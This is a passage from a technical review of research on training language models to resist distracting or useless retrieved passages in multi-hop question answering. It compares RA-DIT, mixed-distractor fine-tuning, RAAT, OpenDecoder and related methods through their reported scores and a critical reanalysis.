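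All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the losses may differ in current models. Luo and colleagues tested the newer Gemini-3.5-flash, but each of their questions depended on a single source, so their results don't show how large the losses are on multi-step questions.

### When the model chooses its own searches

A search agent is a model that decides what to look up and when to stop. Lee and colleagues gave their reasoning models tools such as a retriever and a calculator, and let them plan over several steps. The agents did better than the same models without tools on clean inputs, but worse when the inputs included any of the three kinds of distractor.

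Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely too heavily on what their tools return, and that a mistake in one step carries into the planning of the next. They did not test these explanations separately, but the second follows from how the system works. Once the model has wrongly identified Nevertire as the end of the highway, its later searches are about Nevertire, and the retriever returns more passages about it. Soon most of the prompt is about the wrong town, and the passage that could correct the mistake is one among many. The system that mistook William Cooper Nell for the publisher of The North Star failed in this way, using its remaining searches to look up his marriage.

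More searching can also repair an error, if a later passage happens to mention the right entity. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) studies both outcomes by taking runs in which an agent answered correctly and spoiling a single step. For example, it removes that step's passages, replaces them with irrelevant ones, or adds an outdated claim. The agent then continues from that step with new searches, which shows how a bad passage affects the rest of the chain. Editing the record of a finished run cannot show this.

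Pothuru and colleagues tested whether the step they had spoiled could be identified after a run ended in a wrong answer. One automatic method selects the earliest step whose passages do not contain the words of the correct answer. For a multi-hop question, that is nearly always the first step, because the first passage is only supposed to identify the bridge entity. On three-hop MuSiQue questions answered by Claude Haiku 4.5, the method selected the first step in 96% of the failures, wherever the fault was. A language model given the full record and the correct answer did better, but when the fault was at the second or third step, it still picked the right step in less than half of the failures.

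A subtler fault is a single changed fact in otherwise relevant passages, as might occur in an outdated document. Pothuru and colleagues introduced such changes in runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and 51 runs failed after a change at the second step. The language model identified that step as the faulty one in 49% of these runs. Another method repaired the search at one step at a time, left everything else unchanged, and asked for a new answer. It identified the faulty step in 59% of the runs, which is not a statistically significant improvement. The figure fell to 14% when the agent could also redo all the later steps after each repair.

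That drop probably occurs because the method tries the first step before the second, and redoing everything after the first step also replaces the spoiled search at the second. The answer then comes out right, so the method attributes the error to the first step. Restarting from an early step may therefore correct the answer even when nobody can tell which passage caused the error. Identifying that passage requires holding the other steps fixed.

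## The RA-DIT experiment: instruction tuning with and without retrieved passages

One way to make a model harder to mislead is to train it on the passages a retriever returns, including the useless ones. Lin and colleagues tried this in 2023 by fine-tuning the same model twice on the same 20 datasets, once with retrieved passages in the prompts and once without. They then compared the two versions on HotpotQA and five other tasks.

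The full method, RA-DIT (retrieval-augmented dual instruction tuning), is "dual" because it tunes the answering model and the retriever in separate steps. Tuning the retriever did little for HotpotQA. Later papers often use the answering-model step as a baseline. *ImpRAG* (2025) compares its system with it, and *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) includes several methods of the same kind.

### Two versions of one model

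Both versions started from LLaMA 65B, a pre-trained model with 65 billion parameters. The 20 datasets consisted of one of dialogues, five of standalone questions, eight of reading comprehension, one of news summaries and five with step-by-step reasoning. HotpotQA was not one of them. The conventional version (IT, for instruction tuning) was trained on the instructions without retrieved passages. For the retrieval-augmented version (RA-IT), the retriever supplied its top three passages, so most questions became three training examples, each with a different passage but the same output.

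The conventional version also trained on passages, because reading comprehension and summarization tasks come with a text, but a person had usually chosen that text to fit the question. The main exception was SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which some questions have no answer in their passage and the desired output is "I don't know". Those examples taught the model to abstain when a passage doesn't fit the question. RA-IT trained on SQuAD 2.0 as well, but its training data also included many useless passages followed by the correct answer, which pushes the model to answer anyway.

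Lin and colleagues trained for up to 500 steps with 128 sequences each, and the best 65B version came after 300 steps. Training this brief probably changes how a model responds more than what it knows.

### Combining the answers from ten passages

LLaMA could read at most 2,048 tokens at once, too few for ten passages of up to 200 words. Lin and colleagues therefore ran the model once per passage and took the weighted average described earlier, a method from *REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023).

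Shi and colleagues averaged the next-token probabilities across runs, so every run continued with the same token. Lin and colleagues had the model write a whole answer from each passage, then averaged the probabilities of the different answers. They chose this simpler method because it needs fewer GPUs.

Lewis and colleagues tried both kinds of averaging in 2020. Token-by-token averaging can take different parts of an output from different passages, and it did better at writing quiz clues, which often combine two facts. It would help less on HotpotQA, where the answer is usually one name or number.

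Averaging whole answers across passages requires a probability for each answer given each passage, even when the model wrote a different answer from that passage. Lewis and colleagues describe a thorough method, which runs the model again to get the missing probability, and a fast one, which counts it as zero.

Lin and colleagues also tried putting three passages into one prompt. On HotpotQA, RA-IT scored 39.5 with the single prompt and 39.9 with separate prompts. This surprised them because the dataset is supposed to require two sources. The model had trained with one passage at a time, so the comparison may favor separate prompts. Averaged over the six tasks, the single prompt scored slightly higher (50.9 against 50.1).

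### Scores on HotpotQA

The table shows exact-match scores on HotpotQA's development questions, with either no worked examples in the prompt (the "zero-shot" columns) or five (the "five-shot" columns).

| Passages | Untuned, zero-shot | IT, zero-shot | RA-IT, zero-shot | Untuned, five-shot | IT, five-shot | RA-IT, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 20.0 | 26.8 | 23.8 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
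| 1 | 25.8 | 33.3 | 37.6 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 35.2 | 39.9 | 40.8 | 40.0 | 40.6 |
| 10 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 40.6 | 41.2 |

RA-IT led by 6.1 points with ten passages and no worked examples. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The two versions were never compared on HotpotQA's test questions. Lin and colleagues also used the development questions to choose a checkpoint, saving the model every 100 steps and keeping the checkpoint with the best average over six tasks, including HotpotQA. With so few checkpoints to choose from, and five other tasks in the average, this selection can explain only a small part of a six-point gap.

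A more serious problem is that RA-IT led IT by 6.8 points even without passages, and resistance to distracting passages can't explain that lead. Ten passages raised IT's score by 13.9 points and RA-IT's by 13.2, so on this dataset RA-IT gained no more from retrieval than IT did.

This is odd, because RA-IT had trained on almost no questions without a passage. Its lead disappeared when the prompt included five worked examples and no passages, with the two versions scoring 30.0 and 29.9. The same happened on zsRE, a task that asks for one fact about a person or thing, where the scores went from 19.0 and 30.9 without examples to 35.4 and 35.2 with them. One explanation for the lead is that training with useless passages gave the model practice in recalling facts, but in that case the lead should have survived the change of prompt.

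It seems more likely that RA-IT had learned to respond in a way that scores well, for example by always giving a short answer. Under exact match, a correct answer with extra words around it is marked wrong. Lin and colleagues noticed that untuned LLaMA scored far lower on two other datasets than its developers had reported. They think the developers counted any response that contained the answer as correct.

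With five worked examples and ten passages, RA-IT's lead shrank to 0.6 points, and both tuned versions scored slightly lower than the untuned model. Each worked example in these prompts came with its own top-ranked passage. Many of those passages must have been useless, so the model could learn from the prompt that a correct answer can follow a useless passage. Tuning seems to help mainly when the prompt doesn't already contain such examples.

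The full system, which includes the tuned retriever, shows a similar pattern on the test set. Without worked examples, it scored 39.7 on HotpotQA, against 32.0 for the untuned system. With five examples, it scored 40.7, against 41.1 for the untuned system. *FedRAG* (2025) summarizes the original experiments as showing that each tuning step helps and the two together help most. That is true of the five-shot average over ten tasks, but tuning the answering model alone raised it only from 53.8 to 53.9, and both steps together raised it to 54.6.

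### A question about a guitarist

Lin and colleagues published two HotpotQA questions that RA-IT answered correctly and IT did not. For each question, they listed the top three of the ten passages, the retriever's weights, and the answer each version wrote from each passage. They also gave each answer's negative log-likelihood. A value of 1.01, for example, corresponds to a probability of $e^{-1.01} \approx 0.36$.

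The first question is "Charlotte Hatherley initially came to prominence in a band formed in what year?" The bridge entity is the rock band Ash, and the answer is 1992.

| Passage | Weight | IT's answer (probability) | Weight × probability | RA-IT's answer (probability) | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her career, including her first concert with Ash in August 1997 | 0.27 | 1997 (0.36) | 0.098 | 1992 (0.31) | 0.085 |
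| A fan's remarks on her solo album, mentioning Ash and "the early 90s" | 0.21 | 1992 (0.38) | 0.079 | 1992 (0.63) | 0.133 |
| A short biography that names Ash | 0.13 | I don't know (0.49) | 0.063 | 1992 (0.58) | 0.076 |

If an answer scores zero for every passage where the model wrote something else, IT's totals are 0.098 for 1997, 0.079 for 1992 and 0.063 for "I don't know". RA-IT's total for 1992 is 0.293. These totals are consistent with the final answers that Lin and colleagues reported, 1997 for IT and 1992 for RA-IT, even though the seven missing passages hold 39% of the weight.

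IT chose the wrong answer by a small margin. If it had given 1992 a probability of just 0.08 when it read the first passage, a full sum across passages would have added 0.27 × 0.08 ≈ 0.02 to the total for 1992. That would have been enough to tie with 1997 if the other two passages added nothing to the total for 1997.

### The highway question again

The second question is the one about the Oxley Highway, with the answer 45,698:

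| Passage | Weight | IT's answer (probability) | Weight × probability | RA-IT's answer (probability) | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parliamentary debate about the Ipswich Motorway | 0.25 | I don't know (0.54) | 0.136 | 10,000 (0.0007) | 0.0002 |
| Post offices for sale, with the town's population | 0.15 | 45,698 (0.68) | 0.103 | 45,698 (0.84) | 0.125 |
| A travel article that puts "in excess of 76,000 people" in the Port Macquarie area | 0.12 | 76,000 (0.39) | 0.047 | 76,000 (0.008) | 0.001 |

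For the model instruction-tuned without retrieved passages (IT), "I don't know" has the largest total, at 0.136, and the correct number, 45,698, has 0.103. For the model tuned with retrieved passages (RA-IT), 45,698 has the largest total, at 0.125, and the two wrong answers together have about 0.001.

RA-IT gave the correct number only slightly more support than IT did. If the system had ignored every "I don't know", IT would also have answered correctly, with support of 0.103 for 45,698 and 0.047 for 76,000. Ignoring those responses would not have helped with the Hatherley question, where 1997 would still have had more support than 1992.

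The third passage is distracting because it concerns the right place but gives a figure for a wider area. Both versions copied its number, 76,000, but IT gave this number a probability of 0.39, while RA-IT gave it 0.008, too low to affect the result. Lin and colleagues also note that when a distracting passage led both versions to a wrong answer, RA-IT was much less confident in that answer.

### Does RA-IT ignore the passages and use its memory?

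Lin and colleagues conclude that RA-IT can ignore noisy passages and answer from its parametric knowledge. The Hatherley question partly supports this. None of the three passages gives 1992 as the year Ash formed, so the model must have recalled or guessed it. But all three name Ash, which is half of the evidence. RA-IT may therefore have used the passages well instead of ignoring them, taking the band from the passages and the year from its weights.

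The IT model also answered 1992 when it read the second passage, so it probably had the fact in its weights too. Its error came from the first passage, which contained a plausible year to copy.

The Oxley question does not fit the paper's interpretation. RA-IT copied the answer from the second passage. When the passage was useless, RA-IT wrote 10,000, which does not appear in the passage, so it evidently had not learned the population of Port Macquarie. The probability of 0.0007 was so low partly because a number takes several tokens, and the probability falls with each token when the model is uncertain. If 10,000 took six tokens, the average probability per token would have been about 0.3.

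RA-IT did better in this example because its guesses carried too little weight to override the answer from the one good passage. IT's abstention was arguably the more sensible response to the motorway passage, but the averaging method counted it as a competing answer.

Two examples chosen because RA-IT got them right can't show how often it relies on memory. Better evidence comes from Li, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-DDR*, who repeated the tuning of the answering model on two smaller models, without tuning the retriever. They divided HotpotQA questions by whether the retrieved passages contained the reference answer. The accuracies were:

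| Model | Answer in the passages? | Untuned, no passages | Untuned, with passages | Tuned, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Yes | 44.7 | 58.0 | 59.7 |
| Llama3-8B | No | 15.9 | 10.5 | 17.9 |
| MiniCPM-2.4B | Yes | 26.7 | 51.7 | 47.6 |
| MiniCPM-2.4B | No | 11.7 | 9.1 | 10.8 |

For Llama3-8B, passages without the answer lowered accuracy from 15.9% to 10.5%, and tuning more than reversed the drop. Tuning raised the model's overall HotpotQA accuracy from 30.1% to 34.9%. Judging by these figures, the passages contained the answer for about 41% of questions, so questions whose passages lacked the answer account for more than four of the roughly five points gained. This is what we would expect if tuning taught the model to rely on its memory when the passages lack the answer, perhaps with the help of a bridge entity from the passages.

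Li and colleagues also looked at questions that the untuned model could answer without passages. When given passages, Llama3-8B answered only 67.3% of these HotpotQA questions correctly before tuning and 79.2% after. Tuning therefore cut the share it got wrong with passages from about a third to about a fifth.

This is the most direct evidence that the RA-DIT recipe reduces harm from passages, but the comparison is with a chat model that had no further tuning, not with one tuned conventionally on the same data. The gain could therefore have come from the retrieved passages in the training examples or simply from more training on questions with short answers.

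The smaller model, MiniCPM-2.4B, benefited much less. It gained 1.7 points when the passages lacked the answer but lost 4.1 when they contained it, and its overall accuracy fell from 26.7% to 26.1%. Without passages, it scored lower on HotpotQA after tuning than before, which Li and colleagues attribute to forgetting.

They also tested noise directly by replacing some of the top five passages with ones ranked near 100th, always keeping one that contained the answer. The tuned model's results were inconsistent, and in some settings it did worse than the untuned one. In the original experiments, by contrast, smaller models gained more, though the smallest had 7 billion parameters.

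Relying on memory can also lead a model to answer incorrectly when the passages contain the right answer. One question asked when the manager who recruited David Beckham was in charge of Manchester United. The passage says that Alex Ferguson signed with the club in November 1986 and retired at the end of the 2012–13 season. After RA-DIT tuning, MiniCPM answered "1992 to 2013". Without passages, the untuned model had answered "1992–2003", so the wrong starting year probably came from the model's weights and the correct final year from the passage.

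### From one passage to ten

If training with retrieved passages makes a model robust to noise, the benefit should grow as the system adds lower-ranked passages, which are more often useless. The clearest sign of robustness in the original experiments is that IT's zero-shot score on HotpotQA fell from 35.2 with three passages to 33.9 with ten, while RA-IT's stayed level, at 39.9 and 40.0.

A fall of 1.3 points is only about 30 questions, but two other tasks showed a similar pattern. The table gives the change in zero-shot score between one passage and ten. In T-REx, as in zsRE, the model has to supply single facts. In FEVER it judges whether a statement is true, and in AIDA it identifies the Wikipedia page that a name in a text refers to.

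| Task | Untuned | IT | RA-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +5.2 | +0.6 | +2.4 |
| zsRE | +9.8 | −2.9 | +5.4 |
| T-REx | +8.8 | +1.0 | +4.7 |
| FEVER | +2.6 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| AIDA | +5.7 | +6.6 | +5.6 |

On the first three tasks, going from one retrieved passage to ten helped IT little or not at all, while RA-IT kept improving. On zsRE, RA-IT's lead over IT grew from 2.8 points with one passage to 11.1 with ten. Most zsRE questions need only one fact, so the effect is clearer there than on the multi-hop dataset.

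On the other two tasks, FEVER and AIDA, IT instead gained more from extra passages than RA-IT did. With ten passages, IT led by 4.2 points on FEVER and 3.3 on AIDA, so RA-IT was not better at handling passages in general.

The untuned model also kept improving as passages were added, and on the first three tasks it gained more than either tuned version. Conventional tuning therefore seems to have created the trouble with extra passages that retrieval-augmented tuning avoided.

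The model's "I don't know" answers are a likely cause, because the system weights each answer's probability by passage and adds the results. Suppose one passage has a weight of 0.25 and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, which contributes 0.20. Two useless passages have weights of 0.10 each, and the model answers "I don't know" on both with a probability of 0.55, which contributes 0.11 in total. The correct answer wins with these three passages. If seven more useless passages with a combined weight of 0.55 are added, and the model abstains on them with the same probability, the total for "I don't know" rises to about 0.41 and exceeds that of the correct answer.

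Wrong guesses do less harm here because they tend to differ from one passage to the next, so their probabilities rarely add up, whereas abstentions are always worded the same way and their probabilities do. RA-IT guesses where IT abstains, so its errors are less likely to outweigh a correct answer.

If this explanation is right, part of RA-IT's advantage with ten passages comes from the averaging method and would disappear in a system that puts all the passages in one prompt. A simple test would be to discard every "I don't know" when another passage produced an answer, and compare the two versions again. The Oxley question suggests that IT would recover some of its lost answers, but the Hatherley question suggests that some real distraction would remain. Lin and colleagues left the use of these abstentions to future work.

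## Mixing useful and useless passages in supervised fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues trained on whatever their retriever returned, so they did not control how many passages were useless or how misleading those passages were. Other researchers have chosen the passages deliberately. Their methods differ in where the useless passages come from, how closely those passages resemble the question, and how many training examples contain them. Some also train the model on the intermediate steps of a multi-hop answer.

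### Training on every step of a chain

A single-hop training example needs only a passage, the question and the correct answer. A multi-hop example also needs sub-questions and intermediate answers, which Yoran and colleagues produced in four steps:

1. GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, received each question without passages and wrote a chain of sub-questions and answers.
2. A program discarded doubtful chains. 2WikiMultiHopQA supplies the intermediate answers, so the program kept only chains that contained them. StrategyQA supplies only final answers, so GPT-3 wrote five chains per question, and the program kept one of them only if all five reached the correct answer.
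3. The program cut each chain into steps. Each step became one training example, with the earlier steps as the input and the next sub-question or answer as the desired output.
4. For each step, the program added the top-ranked search result, a low-ranked one or a random passage, with equal probability.

The researchers read 50 chains from each dataset and judged more than 95% correct for 2WikiMultiHopQA and about 90% for StrategyQA. The training sets were small. The 2WikiMultiHopQA set had 500 questions and 1,539 examples, and tuning Llama-2-13B took at most three and a half hours on one GPU.

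The second step also limits the risk that the model learns to guess facts it does not know. Yoran and colleagues likewise dropped single-hop questions that GPT-3 could not answer from memory, though they acknowledge that the much smaller Llama-2-13B may not know the answers to all the remaining questions.

They tuned two more versions for comparison, one on the same steps without passages and one with top-ranked passages only. The F1 scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA, next to those of the untuned model with worked examples in its prompt, were:

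| Training | No passages | Top-ranked | Low-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.1 | 29.6 | 17.5 |
| Steps without passages | 42.2 | 64.6 | 40.8 | 40.4 |
| Steps with top-ranked passages | (not tested) | 66.7 | 43.9 | 37.5 |
| Steps with the equal mixture | (not tested) | 66.9 | 45.0 | 41.6 |

Fine-tuning on the mixture beat fine-tuning on top-ranked passages alone by 0.2 points when the model was tested with top-ranked passages, 1.1 with low-ranked ones and 4.1 with random ones. Averaged over 2WikiMultiHopQA, StrategyQA and the single-hop Natural Questions, the gains were 0.2, 0.4 and 3.2 points, respectively. So the mixture mainly protects against random passages, which a working search engine rarely returns, and makes almost no difference when search results are good.

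Fine-tuning of any kind also accounted for most of the resistance to random passages. The model trained without passages scored 40.4 when given random ones, against 17.5 for the untuned model. Random passages had made the untuned model loop on more than a third of the questions, and training on 1,539 well-formed steps probably taught it to finish its reasoning chains. If so, it improved more at following the format than at judging passages.

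The gains carried over only partly to a new dataset. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2WikiMultiHopQA and StrategyQA together and tested it on Bamboogle. With random passages it scored 43.6, against 39.5 for the untuned model with passage-free worked examples. With top-ranked passages it scored 64.7, against 68.0 for the untuned model. Bamboogle has only about 120 questions, so neither difference is reliable, but fine-tuning did not improve scores across the board as it had on the datasets used for training.

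### Filtering the passages instead

The filter described earlier, which discards the passages when they do not support the model's answers, needs no training. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the filtered system scored lower than the tuned model, with 39.0 against 66.9 for top-ranked passages and 32.0 against 41.6 for random passages.

The filter does better where passages tend to lower scores. On StrategyQA with top-ranked passages, it raised the untuned model's score from 59.6 to 66.2, about the same as its score without passages. The tuned model scored 70.1, but it had also been trained on StrategyQA questions.

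To learn why the filter rejected so many useful passages, Yoran and colleagues read 25 cases per dataset in which passages had led to a correct answer but the filter scored them low. In about half, the filter was wrong. In at least a third of the rest, the answer was correct but did not follow from the passages alone, partly because a model can combine a passage with its own knowledge. For example, the filter would reject a correct answer to the Oxley Highway question if the model took the town from a passage and recalled its population from memory.

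The filter can also accept wrong answers. If the model generates a question about where the highway ends and copies "Nevertire" from a passage about the inland end, the answer passes because the passage supports it. The filter catches unsupported answers, but a distracting passage often supports the wrong answer it causes.

### How many examples should have useless passages

Shen and colleagues included distracting passages in none, 20% or 50% of the training examples. They tuned five models, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Vicuna with 7, 13 and 33 billion, on about 3,000 questions from each of five datasets. Only MuSiQue is multi-hop. AmbigQA covers general knowledge, SciQ covers science, ePQA covers Amazon products, and TopiOCQA has questions that depend on an earlier conversation.

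Each example had either the gold passages or the same number of distracting ones. The distracting passages came from a dense retriever's top ten and were those that shared the fewest words with the answer. The score is recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. Averaged over the five models, with all their weights open to change, the scores were:

| Dataset | Gold passages: 0% / 20% / 50% | Distracting passages: 0% / 20% / 50% | Tuned and tested without passages |
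|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 75.6 / 76.1 / 74.8 | 15.2 / 38.2 / 41.6 | 45.6 |
| SciQ | 81.2 / 82.4 / 81.3 | 30.5 / 53.3 / 55.0 | 59.3 |
| ePQA | 80.0 / 79.1 / 79.0 | 42.2 / 49.5 / 52.7 | 53.2 |
| TopiOCQA | 68.7 / 67.8 / 67.8 | 22.8 / 35.8 / 38.0 | 45.0 |
| MuSiQue | 48.0 / 53.4 / 50.7 | 5.6 / 11.3 / 12.5 | 19.0 |

On the first four datasets, training with useless passages barely lowered scores when the test passages were gold. With distracting passages at test time, the models tuned on the 50% mixture came within half a point of the passage-free score on ePQA and within about four points on AmbigQA and SciQ. On MuSiQue, their score fell by about a third, from 19.0 without passages to 12.5 with distracting ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that the models need more data to learn to handle MuSiQue's longer inputs.

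Part of the gain over gold-only tuning arises because gold-only tuning made the models worse. Before tuning, the five models averaged 36.0 on AmbigQA with distracting passages. Tuning on gold passages alone cut this to 15.2, presumably because the models learned that the passage always holds the answer. Tuning on the 50% mixture gave 41.6, which is 26.4 points better than gold-only tuning but only 5.6 points better than no tuning.

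On MuSiQue with gold passages, the average score rose from 48.0 after gold-only training to 53.4 when half the training examples had distracting passages, but almost all of the gain came from the two Llama 2 models. Llama 2 7B rose from 32.7 to 50.8, though it had scored 43.6 before any tuning, so gold-only training had made it worse. The two larger Vicuna models fell from 53.8 to 48.9 and from 55.7 to 51.4. They also lost 6.6 and 4.5 points when tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. With 200 test questions, any one of these four drops could be chance, but four out of four is suggestive. The 50% mix halves the number of examples in which the model practices combining two facts, and that practice may matter more on MuSiQue than on the other datasets.

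These tests also leave out the usual case in multi-hop search, where a prompt contains some of the gold passages and several useless ones. The models always received either only gold passages or only useless ones.

### How hard the useless passages should be

Amiraz and colleagues used their measure of the distracting effect to choose misleading passages for a training set. They took 800 questions from Natural Questions and gave each one five passages. Half of the questions got one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones, whether retrieved or written by Claude. The other half got five distracting passages. Two comparison sets used the top five passages from an ordinary dense retriever, one with a reranker and one without.

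The test prompts were an equal mixture of the three kinds. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, split by whether the prompt contained a relevant passage:

| Training passages | Llama-3.1-8B, none relevant | Llama-3.1-8B, one or more relevant | Llama-3.2-3B, none relevant | Llama-3.2-3B, one or more relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 12.8 | 56.7 | 15.2 | 51.4 |
| Retriever's top five | 21.0 | 62.4 | 13.3 | 57.1 |
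| Top five after reranking | 19.9 | 63.2 | 11.5 | 56.5 |
| Hard distractors | 32.0 | 59.8 | 21.4 | 55.6 |

Compared with training on the ordinary sets, hard training raised the 8B model's accuracy by 11 to 12 points when no relevant passage was present. When one was present, accuracy fell by up to 3.4 points on Natural Questions and up to 3.9 on PopQA, a set of questions about less famous people and things. Overall accuracy was still highest with hard training on three of the four test datasets. All four are single-hop, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain would outweigh the loss when the answer depends on two passages.

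A third of the test prompts came from the same procedure as the hard training set, which might have favored the model tuned on that set. But the gains on prompts without a relevant passage also appeared when the prompts came from ordinary retrieval, so the shared procedure can't fully explain them.

A bigger problem is that the hard set differs from the others in both its distractors and its share of examples with no relevant passage. By design, half of the hard set's examples have none. The published accuracies imply a share of about 37% across all the Natural Questions test prompts and roughly 31% for those from ordinary retrieval. If the other training sets had similar shares, the hard set gave the model more practice both at answering from memory and at handling misleading passages. Shen and colleagues' results show that the share alone can matter a great deal. Separating the two effects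 would take a fourth training set with easy distractors and the same 50% share.

Another approach lets the model's own errors decide which passages to train on. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, call theirs RAAT. Every training question comes in four versions: with the gold passage alone, and with the gold passage plus a related but unhelpful passage, an off-topic one, or one on the right topic that contains false information. The program computes the loss on all four and trains on

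$$L = L_{\max} + w\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})^2$$

where $L_{\max}$ and $L_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest of the four losses and $w$ is a fixed weight. Suppose the losses are 0.2 with the gold passage alone, 0.9 with the related passage, 0.3 with the off-topic one and 1.4 with the false one. If $w$ is 0.1, the total is $1.4 + 0.1 \times 1.2^2 \approx 1.54$. The update works on the false passage, because that is where the model does worst, and the second term pushes the four losses closer together. A separate part of the training has the model classify which of the four versions it is reading.

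Fang and colleagues report that RAAT improved Llama 2 7B's F1 and exact-match scores under several kinds of noise on a benchmark of three single-hop datasets. All four versions of the prompt include the gold passage, so RAAT never trains a model on prompts without evidence, the case where Amiraz and colleagues saw their largest gains.

Newer models may not need much of this elaborate training. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025), which includes RAAT among its methods, argues that the benefit of such training shrinks as models get stronger. The hard-distractor results are consistent with this. On TriviaQA and WebQA, two of the datasets not used in training, hard training beat the best alternative by 6.7 and 7.6 points for the 3B model but only 2.6 and 2.4 for the 8B model.

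### Forty passages at once

These recipes use few passages per prompt. Jin and colleagues note that most others also stay below ten, including RAFT (2024), which prepares a model for "open-book" questions within one subject area. Their own recipe gives each example the top forty passages from the E5 retriever, without checking which are useful. They used it to tune Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini-1.0-Pro on 50,000 examples, divided equally among Natural Questions, FEVER, a set of conversations and a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

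None of the four training sources is multi-hop, but the nine test datasets include the multi-hop sets HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. On all nine, the tuned models beat the standard chat versions given the same passages, and the tuned models' accuracy generally fell less as the number of passages grew. Training on single-hop questions with long lists of passages therefore seems to help on multi-hop questions too.

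It is harder to say how much of this is resistance to distraction. One test question asks which film features the "Dawes Tomes Mousley Grubbs Fidelity Fiduciary Bank". The top passages name both the song about the bank and the film, *Mary Poppins*. The chat version of Gemma answered "Fidelity Fiduciary Bank", and the tuned version answered with the film. The passages may have distracted the chat model, or it may have misread the question.

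Jin and colleagues' other baseline was a model tuned on the same questions without passages. They also tested it without passages, so its lower scores could reflect the lack of evidence at test time rather than the difference in training. Yoran and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving passages to every version of their model, and training with passages improved scores by only about two points when the search results were good.

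Jin and colleagues went on to vary the training data, using Gemma-2-9B:

- **Sources.** The mixture of four datasets gave higher accuracy on HotpotQA than the same number of examples from any one of them.
- **Number of passages.** Training with forty passages worked best on Natural Questions even when the test prompt contained fewer.
- **Retriever.** A model tuned on E5's passages did better with a similar dense retriever, BGE, than with Contriever, while one tuned on BM25's passages did better with Contriever. Training on both kinds of passages gave the best results with all four retrievers.
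- **Amount of data.** Going from 5,000 examples to 200,000 raised average accuracy on Natural Questions from about 58% to 62%.

Training on forty times as much data made the model more accurate at every passage count but only slightly reduced the accuracy lost to extra passages. Between ten passages and forty, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with 5,000 training examples and by 2.9 points with 200,000.

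Training on passages may also slightly weaken a model's other abilities. When Jin and colleagues added their 50,000 examples to 200,000 ordinary chat examples, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 56.9% to 60.3%, but the score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 5.9 to 5.6 out of 10. They describe general ability as maintained.

### Naming the useful passages before answering

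All of these recipes except Yoran and colleagues' chains train the model to output only the answer, so it must work out for itself which passages to use. Jin and colleagues also tried training the model to explain which passages it used. They gave Gemini-1.5-Pro each training question with its forty passages and the correct answer, and had it write a paragraph that named the useful passages and explained how they led to the answer. If no passage fit, Gemini explained the answer from its own knowledge. The tuned model learned to write such a paragraph before the answer.

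This version did better than the plain one on the test datasets, again including the multi-hop ones. For example, one question was which English chemist discovered the most elements, and according to the second passage, Humphry Davy discovered nine. The plain tuned model answered William Ramsay, who discovered several elements but was Scottish. The version with reasoning picked out the second passage, noted that no other passage credited a chemist with more, and answered Davy.

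Jin and colleagues attribute the gain to practice at telling useful passages from useless ones and to reasoning before answering. The experiment cannot separate these effects, and for multi-hop questions the reasoning could easily account for most of the gain. The method is also slower, since they allowed up to 256 tokens per answer instead of 32.

### Passing on the retriever's scores

Most systems discard the retriever's scores once they have built the prompt. *OpenDecoder* (Mo, Su and colleagues, 2026) feeds them to the answering model. It divides each passage's score by the highest score in the list, gives the question and instructions a score of 1, and uses these scores to adjust the model's attention. The model is then trained to use the adjusted attention. To add noise, *OpenDecoder* keeps the retriever's top five passages, replaces the next five with three lower-ranked passages and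 two irrelevant ones, and shuffles all ten.

They tuned Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and with RbFT, which trains a model on two extra tasks, spotting defective passages and extracting useful ones. The F1 scores were:

| Method | HotpotQA, retrieved | HotpotQA, half replaced | HotpotQA, all irrelevant | 2WikiMultiHopQA, retrieved | 2WikiMultiHopQA, all irrelevant |
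|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 12.06 | 11.05 | 4.20 | 11.23 | 7.41 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.02 | 23.55 | 18.26 | 19.91 | 21.76 |
| RbFT | 29.71 | 25.28 | 22.11 | 23.02 | 24.28 |
| OpenDecoder | 29.44 | 28.76 | 23.59 | 23.63 | 26.99 |

On HotpotQA, replacing half of the passages lowered RbFT's score by 4.4 points and OpenDecoder's by 0.7. This is some of the most direct evidence that a training recipe can make a model more robust to noisy passages on a multi-hop dataset. But the test noise follows the same pattern as the noise in OpenDecoder's training.

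On 2WikiMultiHopQA, all three tuned models unexpectedly scored higher with ten irrelevant passages than with the retriever's ten highest-ranked passages. Tolerating bad passages is worth little if the good ones do not help, and here the highest-ranked passages evidently gave a 3-billion-parameter model no net benefit.

Ordinary fine-tuning doubled the F1 score on HotpotQA mostly because it taught the model to write shorter answers, which F1 favors. The paper also reports "exact match" scores, and the untuned model's is 20.73, well above its F1 of 12.06. True exact match cannot exceed F1, because an answer that matches exactly has an F1 of 1, so the reported measure is probably substring match. The fine-tuned model scored 20.17 on it, no better than the untuned one. With ten irrelevant passages, fine-tuning raised the same measure from 9.67 to 15.07, which looks like a real gain.

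The paper attributes OpenDecoder's advantage with irrelevant passages to low scores steering the model back to the question and its own knowledge. The scaling seems to rule this out, because the program divides the scores by the highest one in the list. The best of ten useless passages therefore always gets a 1, the same as the question, so the scores show which passages are better than others but not that all of them are bad.

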